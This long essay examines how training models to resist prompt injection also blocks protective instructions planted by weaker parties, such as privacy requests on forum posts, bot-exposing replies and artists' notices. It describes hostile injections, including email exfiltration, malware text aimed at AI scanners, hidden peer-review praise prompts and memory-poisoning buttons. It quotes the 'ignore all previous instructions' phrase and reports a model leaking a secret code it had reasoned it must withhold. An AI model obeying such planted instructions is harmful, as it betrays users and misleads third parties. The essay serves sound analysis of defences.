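# When hardening AI models against prompt injection removes protections that weaker parties rely on

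## Who gives a model instructions, and who is affected by them

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that an AI language model reads while working for someone else, in order to steer the model. Attackers use it to hijack models, so developers train models to disregard instructions found in such text. But some people plant instructions to protect themselves, for example to keep a model from profiling them or to expose an automated account that poses as a person. Training that blocks attackers' instructions tends to block these protective ones too, because of how a model receives its instructions.

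### One stream of text

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from all the tokens before it. Suppose a recruiter uses a model to screen job applications. The software company that built the screening tool wrote standing instructions on how to score applicants. The recruiter asks for scores on today's batch, and the tool adds the text of each CV. The model receives all of this joined end to end. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's whole world as one continuous stream, which also includes the earlier conversation, any web pages the model has fetched and its own written reasoning.

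Developers put labels in the stream to mark the start of the user's message or the output of a tool such as a web search, and they train the model to give the labelled passages different weight. But the labels are also tokens, and the model has to learn what they mean as it learns everything else. Ye and colleagues measured how models internally represent the source of a passage and found that a model often treats a passage as if it came from a different source than the one its label names.

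Older software can separate commands from data more reliably than language models can. Databases, for example, take commands in a language called SQL, and in the 1990s attackers learned to type SQL commands into web forms that expected something harmless, like a surname. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the typed-in data to the database separately, so that the database can never run the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models allow no such fix, because a model only predicts the next token and makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions. The article calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A "confused deputy" is a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's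 behalf. David C expects that developers will be able to make prompt injection rarer and less damaging but may never get rid of it.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. His definition, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is an attack on an application that joins untrusted text to trusted instructions from whoever built the application. An attack is prompt injection only if the application joins the two. Jailbreaking is an attempt to get around the safety rules built into the model itself. For example, a user might talk a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon, which doesn't require text from anyone else.

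People confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking often enough that Willison (2024) wrote a post called *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. The two do overlap. Ye and colleagues count it as both when a user writes a message that imitates the standing instructions of the company running the chatbot, hoping the model will drop its safety rules. But the conflict is usually different. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the rules of the company that trained the model, while in an injection, an outsider typically acts against the people the model is working for and may ask for something that breaks no safety rule.

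The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man distinguishes between direct and indirect prompt injection. In a direct injection, someone types the instruction into the chat box. *Indirect prompt injection in the real world*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes how people persuaded a car dealership's chatbot to sell them a vehicle for one dollar, though the dealership did not honour the sale. In an indirect injection, someone who never uses the system puts the instruction in a web page, document or email that the model later reads on another person's behalf. David C gives the example of a job applicant who tells the screening model to approve a CV by hiding a line in it that the recruiter may never notice.

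Indirect injection is the kind that matters most to people outside the conversation, because they can often reach the model only by writing something it will later read.

### Operators, users and data subjects

In the recruitment example, the software company is the *operator*, the company, agency or person that deploys a model and sets its standing instructions. The recruiter is the *user*, who gives the model its task in a particular session. The applicant is a *data subject*, a person whose information the model processes but who does not direct it. Data protection law also uses this term, but here it has a broader meaning and covers anyone whose words, work or personal details a model handles, whether or not a statute gives them any rights.

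People move between these positions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in which the developer Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, classes someone as an operator or a user by their role in the conversation. A programmer who builds an app and then uses it is both. Some operators run automated pipelines with no human user present.

Anthropic's document uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The principals are Anthropic, operators and users. Operators usually instruct the model through standing instructions at the start of the conversation, and users through their own messages. Everything else, including documents, search results and tool outputs, counts as input to the conversation. Claude should consider instructions in that input as information but is not obliged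 to follow them. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should note their presence and decide what to do based on what its principals want.

OpenAI makes much the same distinction. In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public account of how its models should behave, instructions come from OpenAI, from "developers" (customers who build on its models, so roughly the operators) and from users. Quoted text and tool output have no authority by default. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), also from OpenAI, names the same three sources. Both companies rank their sources in case their instructions conflict, but the rankings don't include a data subject who is neither operator nor user.

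However, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 version of the Model Spec clarified that a model may sometimes treat tool output as having implicit authority, when this fits what the user intends and avoids unintended side effects. For example, a user might ask a model to follow the set-up steps on a company's internal wiki. The person who wrote the page then steers the model, but only because the user wanted the model to follow those steps.

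The companies do still tell their models to consider other people. Askell and colleagues want Claude to care about the interests and wellbeing of people who are not its principals, and to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side. OpenAI wants its models to consider the likely preferences of third parties when they interpret an instruction, and to favour ways of working that disrupt non-users least. It also rules out the use of its models for mass surveillance. These are statements of intent, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully live up to them. Even if they did, a data subject would get some consideration from a system working for somebody else, which is worth something, but would still have no recognised way to tell it to stop.

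### Alice on both sides

Suppose Alice posts on a public gardening forum. Over several years she mentions a late frost, the bus she takes to her allotment, the year she left school and what she paid for a new boiler, but never her address or salary. A data broker, a company that compiles and sells information about individuals, gives her posts to a model and instructs it to infer the author's home town, age and income. The broker adds the model's three estimates to a file and sells it. The broker is both operator and user. Alice is the data subject, and she will probably never hear about any of this.

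Alice suspects that this happens, so she adds a line to her posts telling any AI that reads them not to infer personal details about her. If the model follows the instruction, the broker gets blanks instead of estimates. Otherwise, the line becomes more evidence the model can use to infer things about her.

Alice wants to keep talking to other gardeners without supplying a profile to companies she has never dealt with. She isn't after the broker's files or money. The broker wants complete records at a low price, and a model that does the job it was hired for. The broker would point out that the posts are public and that a patient human reader could draw the same conclusions from them. That is true, but paying people by the hour to read them would make the business much less profitable. The model's developer wants operators to feel safe giving its product text written by strangers, since many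 commercial uses involve little else. The broker is the developer's customer, and the developer may have no dealings with Alice.

In the reverse case, Alice is the user. She asks her own assistant, a model with access to her email, to summarise a web article. A stranger has added a line to the page telling any AI that reads it to look through the reader's email and send some of it to an outside address. If the assistant follows that instruction, it leaks Alice's private correspondence, possibly without her noticing. The stranger is in the position Alice had on the forum, outside the conversation and able to influence the model only through text it reads.

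OpenAI gives a nearly identical example. A user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for help with an email about it, and the last line of the pasted text tells the assistant to search the user's mail for sensitive data and forward what it finds. OpenAI wants the model to draft the email, point out the odd line, and not act on that line unless the user confirms. This is the right behavior for Alice's assistant. But if the broker's model behaved the same way on the forum, it would report Alice's line to the broker and ask whether to follow it.

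Both lines exploit the same weakness. Someone outside the conversation writes a sentence, a model reads it while doing a task for someone else, and the sentence has an effect only if the model treats it as a command. The requests themselves are very different. Alice asks a model not to do something with information about her, while the stranger asks it to act on Alice's information, using access she granted. A human clerk would see the difference immediately, but whether a model's defences respond to it depends on how they work. Ye and colleagues distinguish between a model that resists an injection because it correctly identifies where the text came from and one that resists because the request resembles attacks from its training. The first would ignore both lines. The second might refuse to forward the email but comply with Alice's request, which doesn't resemble any attack it has seen.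 They think current defences mostly work in the second way, and consider this a defect because a new kind of attack gets through.

In practice, as in the example, people use the same channel for both purposes. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two catalogues of internet-connected machines, and confirmed about 15,300 injected instructions. Roughly 4,000 were meant to protect data, 3,000 to identify AI bots, and 1,500 to manipulate what models say about someone's reputation. Alice's case would be unusual among them, since site operators wrote about 81 per cent of the instructions in the main web crawl, and only 220 out of 12,075 came from sources like forum posts and comments. These figures may understate how many people do what Alice does, because the search relied on a list of nearly 4,000 known phrases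 and would have missed requests in unfamiliar words.

### Removing the weakness

Developers have good reason to want to fix this weakness. David C notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first among the attacks to consider when building on language models. *Hardening* means training a model or designing a system so that the model is less likely to follow injected instructions. For example, developers can train the model to prioritize its real instructions over anything in the data that looks like an instruction, or mark more clearly which text is data. A complete cure would be awkward even if someone found one, because models are useful because they are open to influence. Willison quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who observes that we want a model's data to affect how it behaves and calls this "a feature, not a bug".

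Some defences limit the damage from prompt injection without fixing the underlying weakness. David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Alice's assistant could then be fooled by everything on the stranger's page and still have no access to her email. The rule would make little difference to her line on the forum, which is only a request not to do something and so requires no privileges.

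Hardening, by contrast, changes which instructions a model will obey. If it worked perfectly, no model would ever follow instructions planted in the material it reads. Alice's correspondence would be safer, but so would the broker's supply of profiles. This raises the questions of who gains, who loses, and how much the losers had to begin with.

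## How the instruction hierarchy treats text written by outsiders

Before training a model to ignore planted instructions, a developer has to decide whose instructions count. The usual answer is an *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking of instruction sources that determines which one the model should obey when they conflict. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the idea in 2024. According to *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), the original ranking put the system message first, where the company that provides the model sets general rules, followed by the user's messages and then the results of tools, such as a search engine. OpenAI has since added a rank for developers, who are roughly the operators, so the order is now system, developer, user, tool.

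Web pages, forum posts and emails usually reach a model through a tool, so an outsider's words usually have the lowest rank. OpenAI's first public rules for its models, from May 2024, ranked text in much the same order, and the commentary *On OpenAI’s Model Spec* remarks that "It could hardly work any other way." That order seems right for the assistant that reads Alice's email. If a web page could outrank the user who asked for a summary of it, anyone with a website could command any assistant that read it.

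### Applying the rule to Alice's line

Guo and colleagues write the hierarchy as a procedure. Start with every response the model could give. Take the highest-ranking source and keep only the responses that satisfy its instructions, then do the same for the next source down, and so on to the bottom. If a source's instructions would leave no responses at all, skip that source and carry on with the set as it stood. In symbols, B_0 is the set of all possible responses, C_i is the set of responses that satisfy source number i, and B_i is what remains after that source:

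```
B_i = B_(i-1) ∩ C_i    if at least one response is in both sets
B_i = B_(i-1)          otherwise
```

Any response in the final set is acceptable. Here is the procedure for the data broker who wants to profile Alice from her posts on the gardening forum:

1. **System.** OpenAI's message contains general rules. Suppose for now that none of them forbids profiling, so that nearly every response remains.
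2. **Developer.** The broker's standing instructions ask for a home town, an age and an income for each forum member. Only responses that give all three remain.
3. **User.** The broker submits Alice's posts. Only responses that give the three estimates for Alice remain.
4. **Tool.** Alice's line accepts only responses that infer nothing about her. None of the remaining responses does that, so the model skips her line.

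The broker gets its estimates however reasonable Alice's request is and however much she stands to lose, because no step in the procedure depends on either.

Suppose the broker's standing instructions also tell the model to leave blanks for anyone who objects to profiling. The developer step then leaves only responses with blanks for objectors, and the model has to work out whether Alice is one. Her line shows that she is. But the model leaves the blanks because the broker told it to, and any clear statement of Alice's wishes would have the same result, whether or not she phrased it as a command.

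Sometimes the operator doesn't care either way. A seed company might ask the model which vegetables the forum's members grow. The model can answer without guessing anything about Alice's home or income, so some responses satisfy both the company and Alice, and a model using the procedure as Guo and colleagues write it would follow her line. OpenAI's published rules are stricter. Under the October version of the *Model Spec* from OpenAI (2025), the model begins by collecting "candidate instructions", and text from tools, quotations and images doesn't qualify unless a source with authority has delegated some of that authority to it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a web page contains an instruction for any language model that visits it to add a "Read more" link to its answer. Adding the link to a summary wouldn't conflict with anything the user asked for, but OpenAI wants the model to leave it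 out because it might lead to a malicious site.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) handles such cases by widening "conflict" to include any instruction that would take the model beyond what a higher-ranking source authorised. The extra link would fail that test, but a request to leave out something that nobody wanted would probably pass. The differences between these versions matter only when the operator is indifferent. The broker wants the profile, so Alice's line fails under all of them.

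Alice might still benefit if a broker's software carelessly pastes her posts into the user's message without quotation marks or another boundary, because her line may then look like part of the broker's own request. OpenAI warns developers that it can be "extremely difficult" for models to tell the two apart, and advises them to put outside text in marked blocks. If they haven't, OpenAI wants the model to guess where the outside text begins and ends and treat it as a quotation.

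### Training a model to follow the hierarchy

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Each task has an instruction from a high-ranking source and an empty slot for a message from a lower-ranking one. The instructions are deliberately easy, such as including the word "kiwi", replying in a particular data format or keeping a PIN secret. If the model fails a task this simple, it has probably followed the wrong source. A short Python program scores the responses, because language models judge these conflicts unreliably. In one case, a system message required a one-word label in lower case and a lower-ranking message asked for a capital letter. The model correctly answered in lower case, but a language model judge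 still scored the attack as successful.

A separate attacker model without safety guardrails writes a message for the empty slot, aiming to make GPT-5-Mini break the high-ranking instruction. It tests the message and revises it based on the score, up to a fixed number of attempts. As GPT-5-Mini improves, the attacker needs better messages to succeed.

A model could do well on most of these tasks by refusing anything that looks suspicious. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues included tasks in which refusal counts as failure. For example, an attacker takes a request for a made-up four-digit test number and rewords it to sound forbidden, and a model guarding a PIN should still supply the number. When they left these tasks out, average robustness rose from 94.1 to 95.7 per cent, but the average score on tests that penalise needless refusal fell from 95.0 to 83.1 per cent and helpfulness from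 77.3 to 61.3 per cent.

The training made the model much harder to turn against its higher-ranking instructions, at a small cost in chat quality:

| Measure reported by Guo and colleagues | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness against people who kept refining their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour (lower is better) | 6.6% | 0.7% |
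| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's older o1 model | 71% | 66% |
| Score for matching users' stylistic preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The human attackers were 127 paid remote workers, who shared a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type they broke. They made more attempts per task against the trained model (about 52, compared with 33) but succeeded less often. The figure for unsafe behaviour comes from conversations in which the trained model had a safety policy in its system message, so it measures how well the model followed a policy it was given. Scores on science and mathematics questions barely changed.

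The injection results matter most for Alice. In Guo and colleagues' published sample tasks, the attacker's message is always in the user's slot, yet the training also made the model resist instructions planted in tool results, including instructions to send malicious emails. GPT-5-Mini seems to have learned a general habit from training tasks about PINs and kiwis, and nothing in that training would teach it to make an exception for a forum member who wants to be left alone.

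### Whose interests the tests measure

Guo and colleagues report no test of how well the model serves the people described in the data it processes. The closest is a training task in which the system message forbids the model to reveal any person's or company's phone number, social security number or email address, and an attacker tries to extract one. The safety evaluation also has a personal data category, which gives the model a policy on such data and then uses conversations to test whether it refuses when it should.

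A model that does well on these tasks will protect some people outside the conversation, provided the operator has chosen to protect them. If a hospital tells its chatbot never to disclose patients' details, this kind of training would make it harder for a caller to talk the chatbot out of that rule. But in both tests the protection comes entirely from the system message, and neither test includes a request from a person who appears in the data.

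The training design would make such a test hard to add. Guo and colleagues excluded tasks that a short program couldn't score objectively, and whether a profile treats Alice fairly is a matter of judgement. Their scoring also depends only on the higher-ranking instruction, so it stays valid whatever the lower-ranking message contains. This is sensible when an attacker writes the lower-ranking message, but a test of whether the model respected Alice's request would have to take her request into account.

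Training on code-scored tasks could still help Alice. The improvement in safety shows that the habit extends to subjects no short program can score, provided a high-ranking message contains the policy. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a broader set of OpenAI tests as a measure of how well models follow the *Model Spec*. Since the Spec includes rules on privacy and third parties, these tests would be the natural place to check how models treat someone in Alice's position.

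### Where the hierarchy still fails

Kariyappa and Suh of NVIDIA tested three models that write out their reasoning before they answer (Gemma-4-31B-IT, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and used that reasoning to find where each failure began. Sometimes a model overlooked a relevant instruction, sometimes it noticed both instructions but gave precedence to the wrong one, and sometimes it reasoned correctly but broke the rule anyway. In one example, the system message contained a secret access code and told the model never to include it in a response. The user asked for an outline of the system's instructions in the style of computer code. The model wrote in its reasoning that the response must not contain the access code, then included it in the outline.

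Failures became more common when Kariyappa and Suh put harmless conversation between the two conflicting instructions. In a test with Gemma, the system message required English and the final request asked for French. The model kept to English 61.7 per cent of the time with one exchange of chat in between, but never with eight. Yet when they asked the same model directly whether the instructions conflicted, it detected the conflict almost every time.

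They used that ability to build monitors. One runs alongside the model and looks for conflicts in the input, and another reviews the draft answer and has the model rewrite it if necessary. Across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3, the better monitor cut failures on rule-following tasks by 81 to 99 per cent. For GPT-5.3, the reduction was 86 per cent against fixed attacks but only 45 per cent against attacks that adapted to the defence. Guo and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker by training a model to attack their finished version of GPT-5-Mini, and the attacker's success rate started low but gradually climbed.

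The long-conversation tests set a user's request against a system message, so they are only indirect evidence about forum posts. If models also stop following earlier instructions when the conflicting text comes from a tool, Alice's line might sometimes take effect because the broker's instructions are too far back in a long batch. Alice couldn't rely on this, since it would depend on how the broker's software arranges its input. It could also hurt her, because a model might likewise fail to follow a more considerate operator's instruction to skip people who object.

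Newer models have continued to improve on at least some of these tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, which the company released in July 2026, show better resistance to direct injection. TechRepublic still advises companies to have ordinary code check every action a model tries to take through a tool. Laboratory scores don't measure how often the injections that people have put on the web succeed.

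### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on outsiders

The step-by-step example assumed that no rule at the top of the hierarchy forbids profiling. But both OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules that are relevant to the broker's request, as well as rules about instructions in documents.

OpenAI wants its models to judge text from tools by where it came from and what the user is likely to have intended. A file of instructions in a programmer's own project folder deserves some trust, while a random web page "should not be trusted at all". The model should ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow low-risk ones that the user clearly intended, and check with the user when an instruction might be intended but could do serious harm. An operator can also give outside text limited authority. In one example, an online shop gives its chatbot a customer's written preferences and tells it to use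 them only for style. The customer has asked the chatbot to use a particular closing phrase and to grant any shipping discount they request. OpenAI wants the model to use the phrase and refuse the discount.

The passage most relevant to people outside the conversation is a privacy rule that no operator or user can override. The model must not answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if that information is somewhere online. For example, if someone who wants a business partnership asks for the home addresses, social security numbers and card details of everyone at a company, the model should decline and suggest another way to make contact.

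OpenAI makes an exception for material the user supplies, which the model may summarise, classify or reformat even if it contains personal data. For example, it may turn an uploaded alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the information, so rearranging it adds little risk. The model may not add sensitive material or infer what is missing.

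It's unclear how far the exception covers the broker. If the broker supplies Alice's posts and asks for a list of the facts in them, the exception seems to apply. But her income isn't in the posts, so an estimate of it would be new material. The privacy rule would forbid the estimate if it counts as private, which OpenAI says depends partly on context. The broker could argue that guessing a stranger's income is ordinary market research, and Alice could reply that it isn't when the guess is attached to her name and offered for sale.

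OpenAI also limits what a model may do on Alice's behalf. Models must not enforce laws or morality on their own initiative, and they may pursue only goals that follow from their instructions and the Spec. So the model should refuse the broker if the privacy rule covers Alice's case. Otherwise, it may consider her likely preferences when the broker's instructions are unclear, but it shouldn't work against the broker. OpenAI mentions no change to the Spec's treatment of untrusted text or third parties in its notes on the two later revisions, from December 2025 and August 2026.

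Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement. Askell and colleagues want Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out any rule they might have written, and to find the best action in cases the rules don't anticipate. Claude doesn't have to obey Alice's line, but it should also care about people who aren't its principals, so her interests should affect what it is willing to do for the broker. Depending on how it weighed them, Claude might refuse the job, leave out the income or produce the full profile, and Alice couldn't know which.

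### Declining to obey a text without disregarding it

OpenAI says in one passage that a model should ignore untrusted text unless a higher-ranking instruction gives that text authority, and in another that the model must treat instructions in it "as information rather than instructions to follow". A model that literally ignored a web page couldn't summarise it, so OpenAI presumably means that the model should not take commands from the page. The hierarchy requires only that the model not obey untrusted text, which is a much weaker requirement than disregarding the information in it.

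Suppose an office manager asks a temp to copy a stack of staff letters, and one has "please don't copy this" written across the top. The temp takes orders from the manager and has no duty to obey whoever wrote the letter. But the temp now knows the writer objects, and may reasonably mention it to the manager before going on. Copying the letter without considering the note would also respect the manager's authority, but the temp would be doing the job less well.

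The same text can call for different treatment in different tasks because, as Kariyappa and Suh write, "a message is not inherently an instruction or data." They imagine an assistant whose system message forbids it to share project details outside the company. An outsider emails to ask when the next model will come out. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the question is information to report. If the user wants the assistant to answer new emails, the question becomes an implied instruction to reveal the release date, which the assistant should not follow.

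Alice's line can likewise affect the result without any model obeying it. If the operator has a rule about people who object, the line shows that the rule applies to her. Under OpenAI's privacy rule, what counts as private depends partly on context, which includes her objection. If a person is reading the output, the model can report the objection and let that person decide. In each case the operator, developer or user keeps control, and Alice gives them information they may not have had.

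A model can treat a text as information without believing it or using it as its author hoped. In another of OpenAI's examples, a model screens blog comments for spam, and one comment promotes a cryptocurrency and tells any language model reading it that it is definitely not spam. The model should classify it as spam. A sensible human moderator would probably treat that claim as a sign of spam. Similarly, the broker's model could conclude from Alice's line that she cares about privacy and knows something about AI, and the broker could add both to her file.

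Attackers can also use information to mislead a model. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through deception or false trust, more than crude commands to override earlier instructions. A web page could falsely tell Alice's assistant that her account will close today unless she confirms her details. An assistant that refuses all commands from web pages could still act on this claim, because it contains no command. Developers therefore have a reason to make models sceptical of outsiders' claims as well as unwilling to follow their commands. But a model made too sceptical might also dismiss an honest objection.

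The training that Guo and colleagues describe doesn't reward a model for noticing an objection either. The scoring program checks whether the response satisfies the higher-ranking instruction, so a model that ignores a planted line can earn the same score whether or not it tells the user about the line. If the task requires a strict format with no extra lines, telling the user would lower the score. Commercial software often needs a strict format too. If the broker's system accepts only a town, an age and an income, the model has nowhere to report that Alice objects, even if it understood her objection.

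## When an injection counts as protection

Under the instruction hierarchy, Alice's line on the gardening forum has the same low rank as a line that a stranger plants to get access to her email. We need to distinguish the two to know what people lose when models stop obeying both. *Protective injection* is prompt injection that a person uses to limit what a model does with that person's own data, work or interests. But people with bad cases can also claim to fit this definition. A job applicant who hides a request for a top score and a criminal who writes a program with an instruction for virus scanners to ignore it are both looking after their own interests.

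Five questions separate most of these cases. The *injector* here is whoever plants the instruction.

1. Is the injector the weaker party, meaning someone whom the model's use affects but who has little say in how it is deployed and little practical redress?
2. Does the instruction concern only the injector's own data or work?
3. Does it block or expose the processing, or does it seek a gain that the injector hasn't earned?
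4. Does it deceive any person? A model that mistakes a forum post for an order has made an error, but nobody has lied to anyone.
5. Who bears the cost, apart from the operator whose processing it blocks or exposes?

Alice does well on all five. She has no say in what the data broker does, she writes only about her own posts, she wants the estimates left out, anyone can read her line, and only the broker loses anything.

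Some of the answers matter more than others. An injection meant to secure an unearned gain isn't protective, whatever the other answers are. A stronger party may have a very good reason to plant an instruction, but it usually has other means, such as making and enforcing rules, so it loses less when models stop obeying planted instructions. Deception and harm to others are matters of degree, and enough of either can disqualify an injection that otherwise looks protective.

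In the table, "yes" always counts in the injector's favour.

| Case | Weaker party? | Only own data or work? | Blocks or exposes? | Free of deception? | Little cost to others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's line on the forum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Telling a suspected bot to drop its instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| An artist's open notice to AI models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
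| A company's warning in its own documents | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A conference's trap for reviewers | No | No | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| A teacher's trap for students | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |
| A job applicant's request for a high score | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | No | No |
| An author's request for a good review | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Malware that tells a scanner it is harmless | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
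| A seller's planted praise | No | No | No | No | No |

### Exposing automated accounts

In May 2024, a user of X replied to an account that advertised adult content, telling it to disregard its instructions and draw a horse in keyboard characters, which it did. The user's boast about it drew 1.8 million views in four days, according to Know Your Meme. Many people tried to repeat the trick, though the original success looked like a one-off. In July, Toby Muresianu wrote a joke about President Biden and received a hostile reply that seemed somewhat artificial. WBUR's *Ignore all previous instructions, continue messing with the bots* (2024) recounts that he asked the account for a poem about tangerines and got a response that only a bot would give.

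In *Ignore All Previous Instructions*, Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026) defend the practice as a form of non-violent civic resistance. They call it jailbreaking, though by Willison's definition it is prompt injection. They argue that people take the volume and repetition of posts as evidence of what a group wants, so a few operators with many automated accounts can make a hostile view look popular. Exposing an account publicly changes how readers understand its posts, though it doesn't remove them. Their main example is a screenshot in which an apparently pro-Russian account interrupts its propaganda to give a cupcake recipe. They note that nobody has verified the screenshot.

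The person who tries this is clearly weaker than whoever runs the account, who may be anonymous and in another country. The instruction less obviously concerns the injector's own affairs, since it mentions no personal data. But the injector has an interest in knowing whether their opponent is a real person, and the instruction affects only a conversation that the account has joined. If the account is posing as a person, its operator is the one deceiving people.

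Day and colleagues think a mistaken accusation does no harm, because a human who gets an absurd request for a recipe will just be confused. That is mostly right, but Securelist found that the phrase had become so common in political arguments that people seemed to be using it to insult real people they disagreed with. Day and colleagues worry more about the opposite mistake. If a bot resists the instruction, onlookers may conclude that it is human and find it more credible than before.

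Reports in 2024 suggested that the trick would stop working. TechRadar's *ChatGPT won't let you give it instruction amnesia anymore* described how OpenAI was introducing the instruction hierarchy, starting with GPT-4o mini, to stop users from overriding a customised chatbot's instructions. The article's examples were a shop's customer service agent and an academic publication's research assistant, whose operators have good reason to want this. But the hierarchy gives a propagandist's standing instructions the same rank as a shop's. TechRadar said a model would respond to an override attempt by saying it couldn't help with the query. An account on X that gave that answer would reveal itself as a bot about as clearly as one that wrote a poem, so the propagandist benefits fully only if the model also stays in character.

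### Malware and product promotion

Researchers at the security company Check Point found what they describe as the first documented malware to contain text addressed to AI models. Many companies now use such models to inspect suspicious programs. Check Point's *AI Evasion* explains that the text was meant to make the models classify the program as harmless, but the attempt failed.

This closely resembles Alice's line in form. The criminal wrote the program, and the planted text is meant to limit what a model does with it. A definition based only on whose work is involved and whether the injection blocks processing would count the text as protection. It doesn't qualify because it is false and the deception would harm the owner of the infected computer. The criminal also isn't the weaker party in any useful sense, because the scanner is working for the people the program would harm.

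Sellers' injections don't even take the form of protection. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one also tries to store an instruction in the memory of the reader's assistant to treat the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Securelist found a cruder version in the code of a software product's home page, which described the product as the best of its kind and instructed chatbots to recommend it passionately.

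A company may praise itself on its own website, but these instructions change the advice that a reader's assistant gives, possibly long after the reader has forgotten the visit. The reader gets worse advice, competitors lose sales, and the company gains customers it didn't win on merit.

### Notices on one's own work

Securelist also found a Brazilian artist's website with a notice forbidding AI systems to read, store or adapt the work on it. The notice was in plain view, unlike the text people hide in CVs, and Securelist assumes that most protests of this kind are meant for human visitors. On the prohibition alone, the artist's case is as good as Alice's. But the artist also asked AI systems to spoil their output by inserting random words and writing every other sentence in French. That would spoil the answer for whoever asked the model about the page, who might be an admirer or someone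 who has difficulty reading.

A blog post called *self-sabotage against llms* objects to a more aggressive tactic, in which writers plant false information so that AI summaries of their work come out wrong. The post argues that this is deceptive, makes the work less accessible, and harms supporters who read with the help of AI. Its author would prefer writers to say openly what they want. The objection is strongest where the sabotage is hard to detect. Readers can tell that something is wrong with a summary full of random French, but they may believe and repeat a fluent false one. A request that the model leave something out, like Alice's, avoids this problem.

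Companies can also protect their own documents this way. *Battling Shadow AI* (van Doorn, 2025) describes how Eye Security, a European security firm, tried to discourage staff from giving confidential files to AI tools it hadn't approved. The firm added a hidden header to documents exported from its internal wiki, with instructions for any model to begin its output with a warning about sensitive data and, if possible, to stop there. The staff who set this up went on holiday and forgot about it, until one of them saw the warning when he asked an AI tool to summarise a meeting he had missed.

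In the firm's later tests, most models displayed such warnings reasonably well, but some flagged the text as suspicious and ignored it. van Doorn expects that as developers defend their models against hostile injection, defensive instructions "may get caught in the crossfire". Eye Security's warnings do well on every criterion except weakness, because an employer can also block unapproved tools on its own computers or discipline people who use them. Losing a warning would therefore inconvenience the employer, whereas Alice has no comparable alternative.

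### Authors who asked for good reviews

Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, other researchers review it, usually anonymously. Nikkei Asia's *Positive review only* (2025) reported that 17 preprints, manuscripts not yet formally reviewed, contained hidden instructions telling AI tools to praise them. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 such papers. Lin considers this a minimum, because authors could have put hidden instructions in the copy they submitted for review and removed them from the public one.

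The authors had a real grievance. The American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA (2025) describes one author whose reviewer had used a language model, didn't respond to follow-up messages and recommended rejection. The other two reviewers leaned towards acceptance, but the editors didn't bring in anyone else. That author later hid instructions in a paper. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, the biologist Timothée Poisot once received a review that still contained a chatbot's stock opening, and his first reaction to Nikkei's findings was that hiding instructions was a brilliant idea. A professor at Waseda University in Japan, who co-wrote one of the papers, told Nikkei Asia that the hidden text was "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". The professor argued that, since many conferences forbid AI reviews, the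 text would affect only reviewers who broke the rules.

Lin rejects this defence because all the instructions that Lin found asked for favourable treatment, and some specified which minor weaknesses the review should mention. Someone who wanted to catch a reviewer would ask for something neutral or absurd, such as a review of a different paper. The defence also has a practical problem, because a trap has to produce something the editor can recognise, and a favourable review looks like any other favourable review. If the instruction works, the editor learns nothing about the reviewer and the paper is more likely to be accepted.

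Lin's approach has the advantage that nobody needs to guess at motives. Because the wording was so similar from paper to paper, Lin suspects many authors copied it without much thought, and so calls the practice a "questionable research practice", a milder charge than misconduct. But the biologist Gitanjali Yadav told *Nature* that messages aimed at AI reviewers should count as misconduct. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) treats them as misconduct when the purpose is a favourable review. ICML's *Publication Ethics* compares such an author to one who offers a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even though the reviewer isn't supposed to accept bribes.

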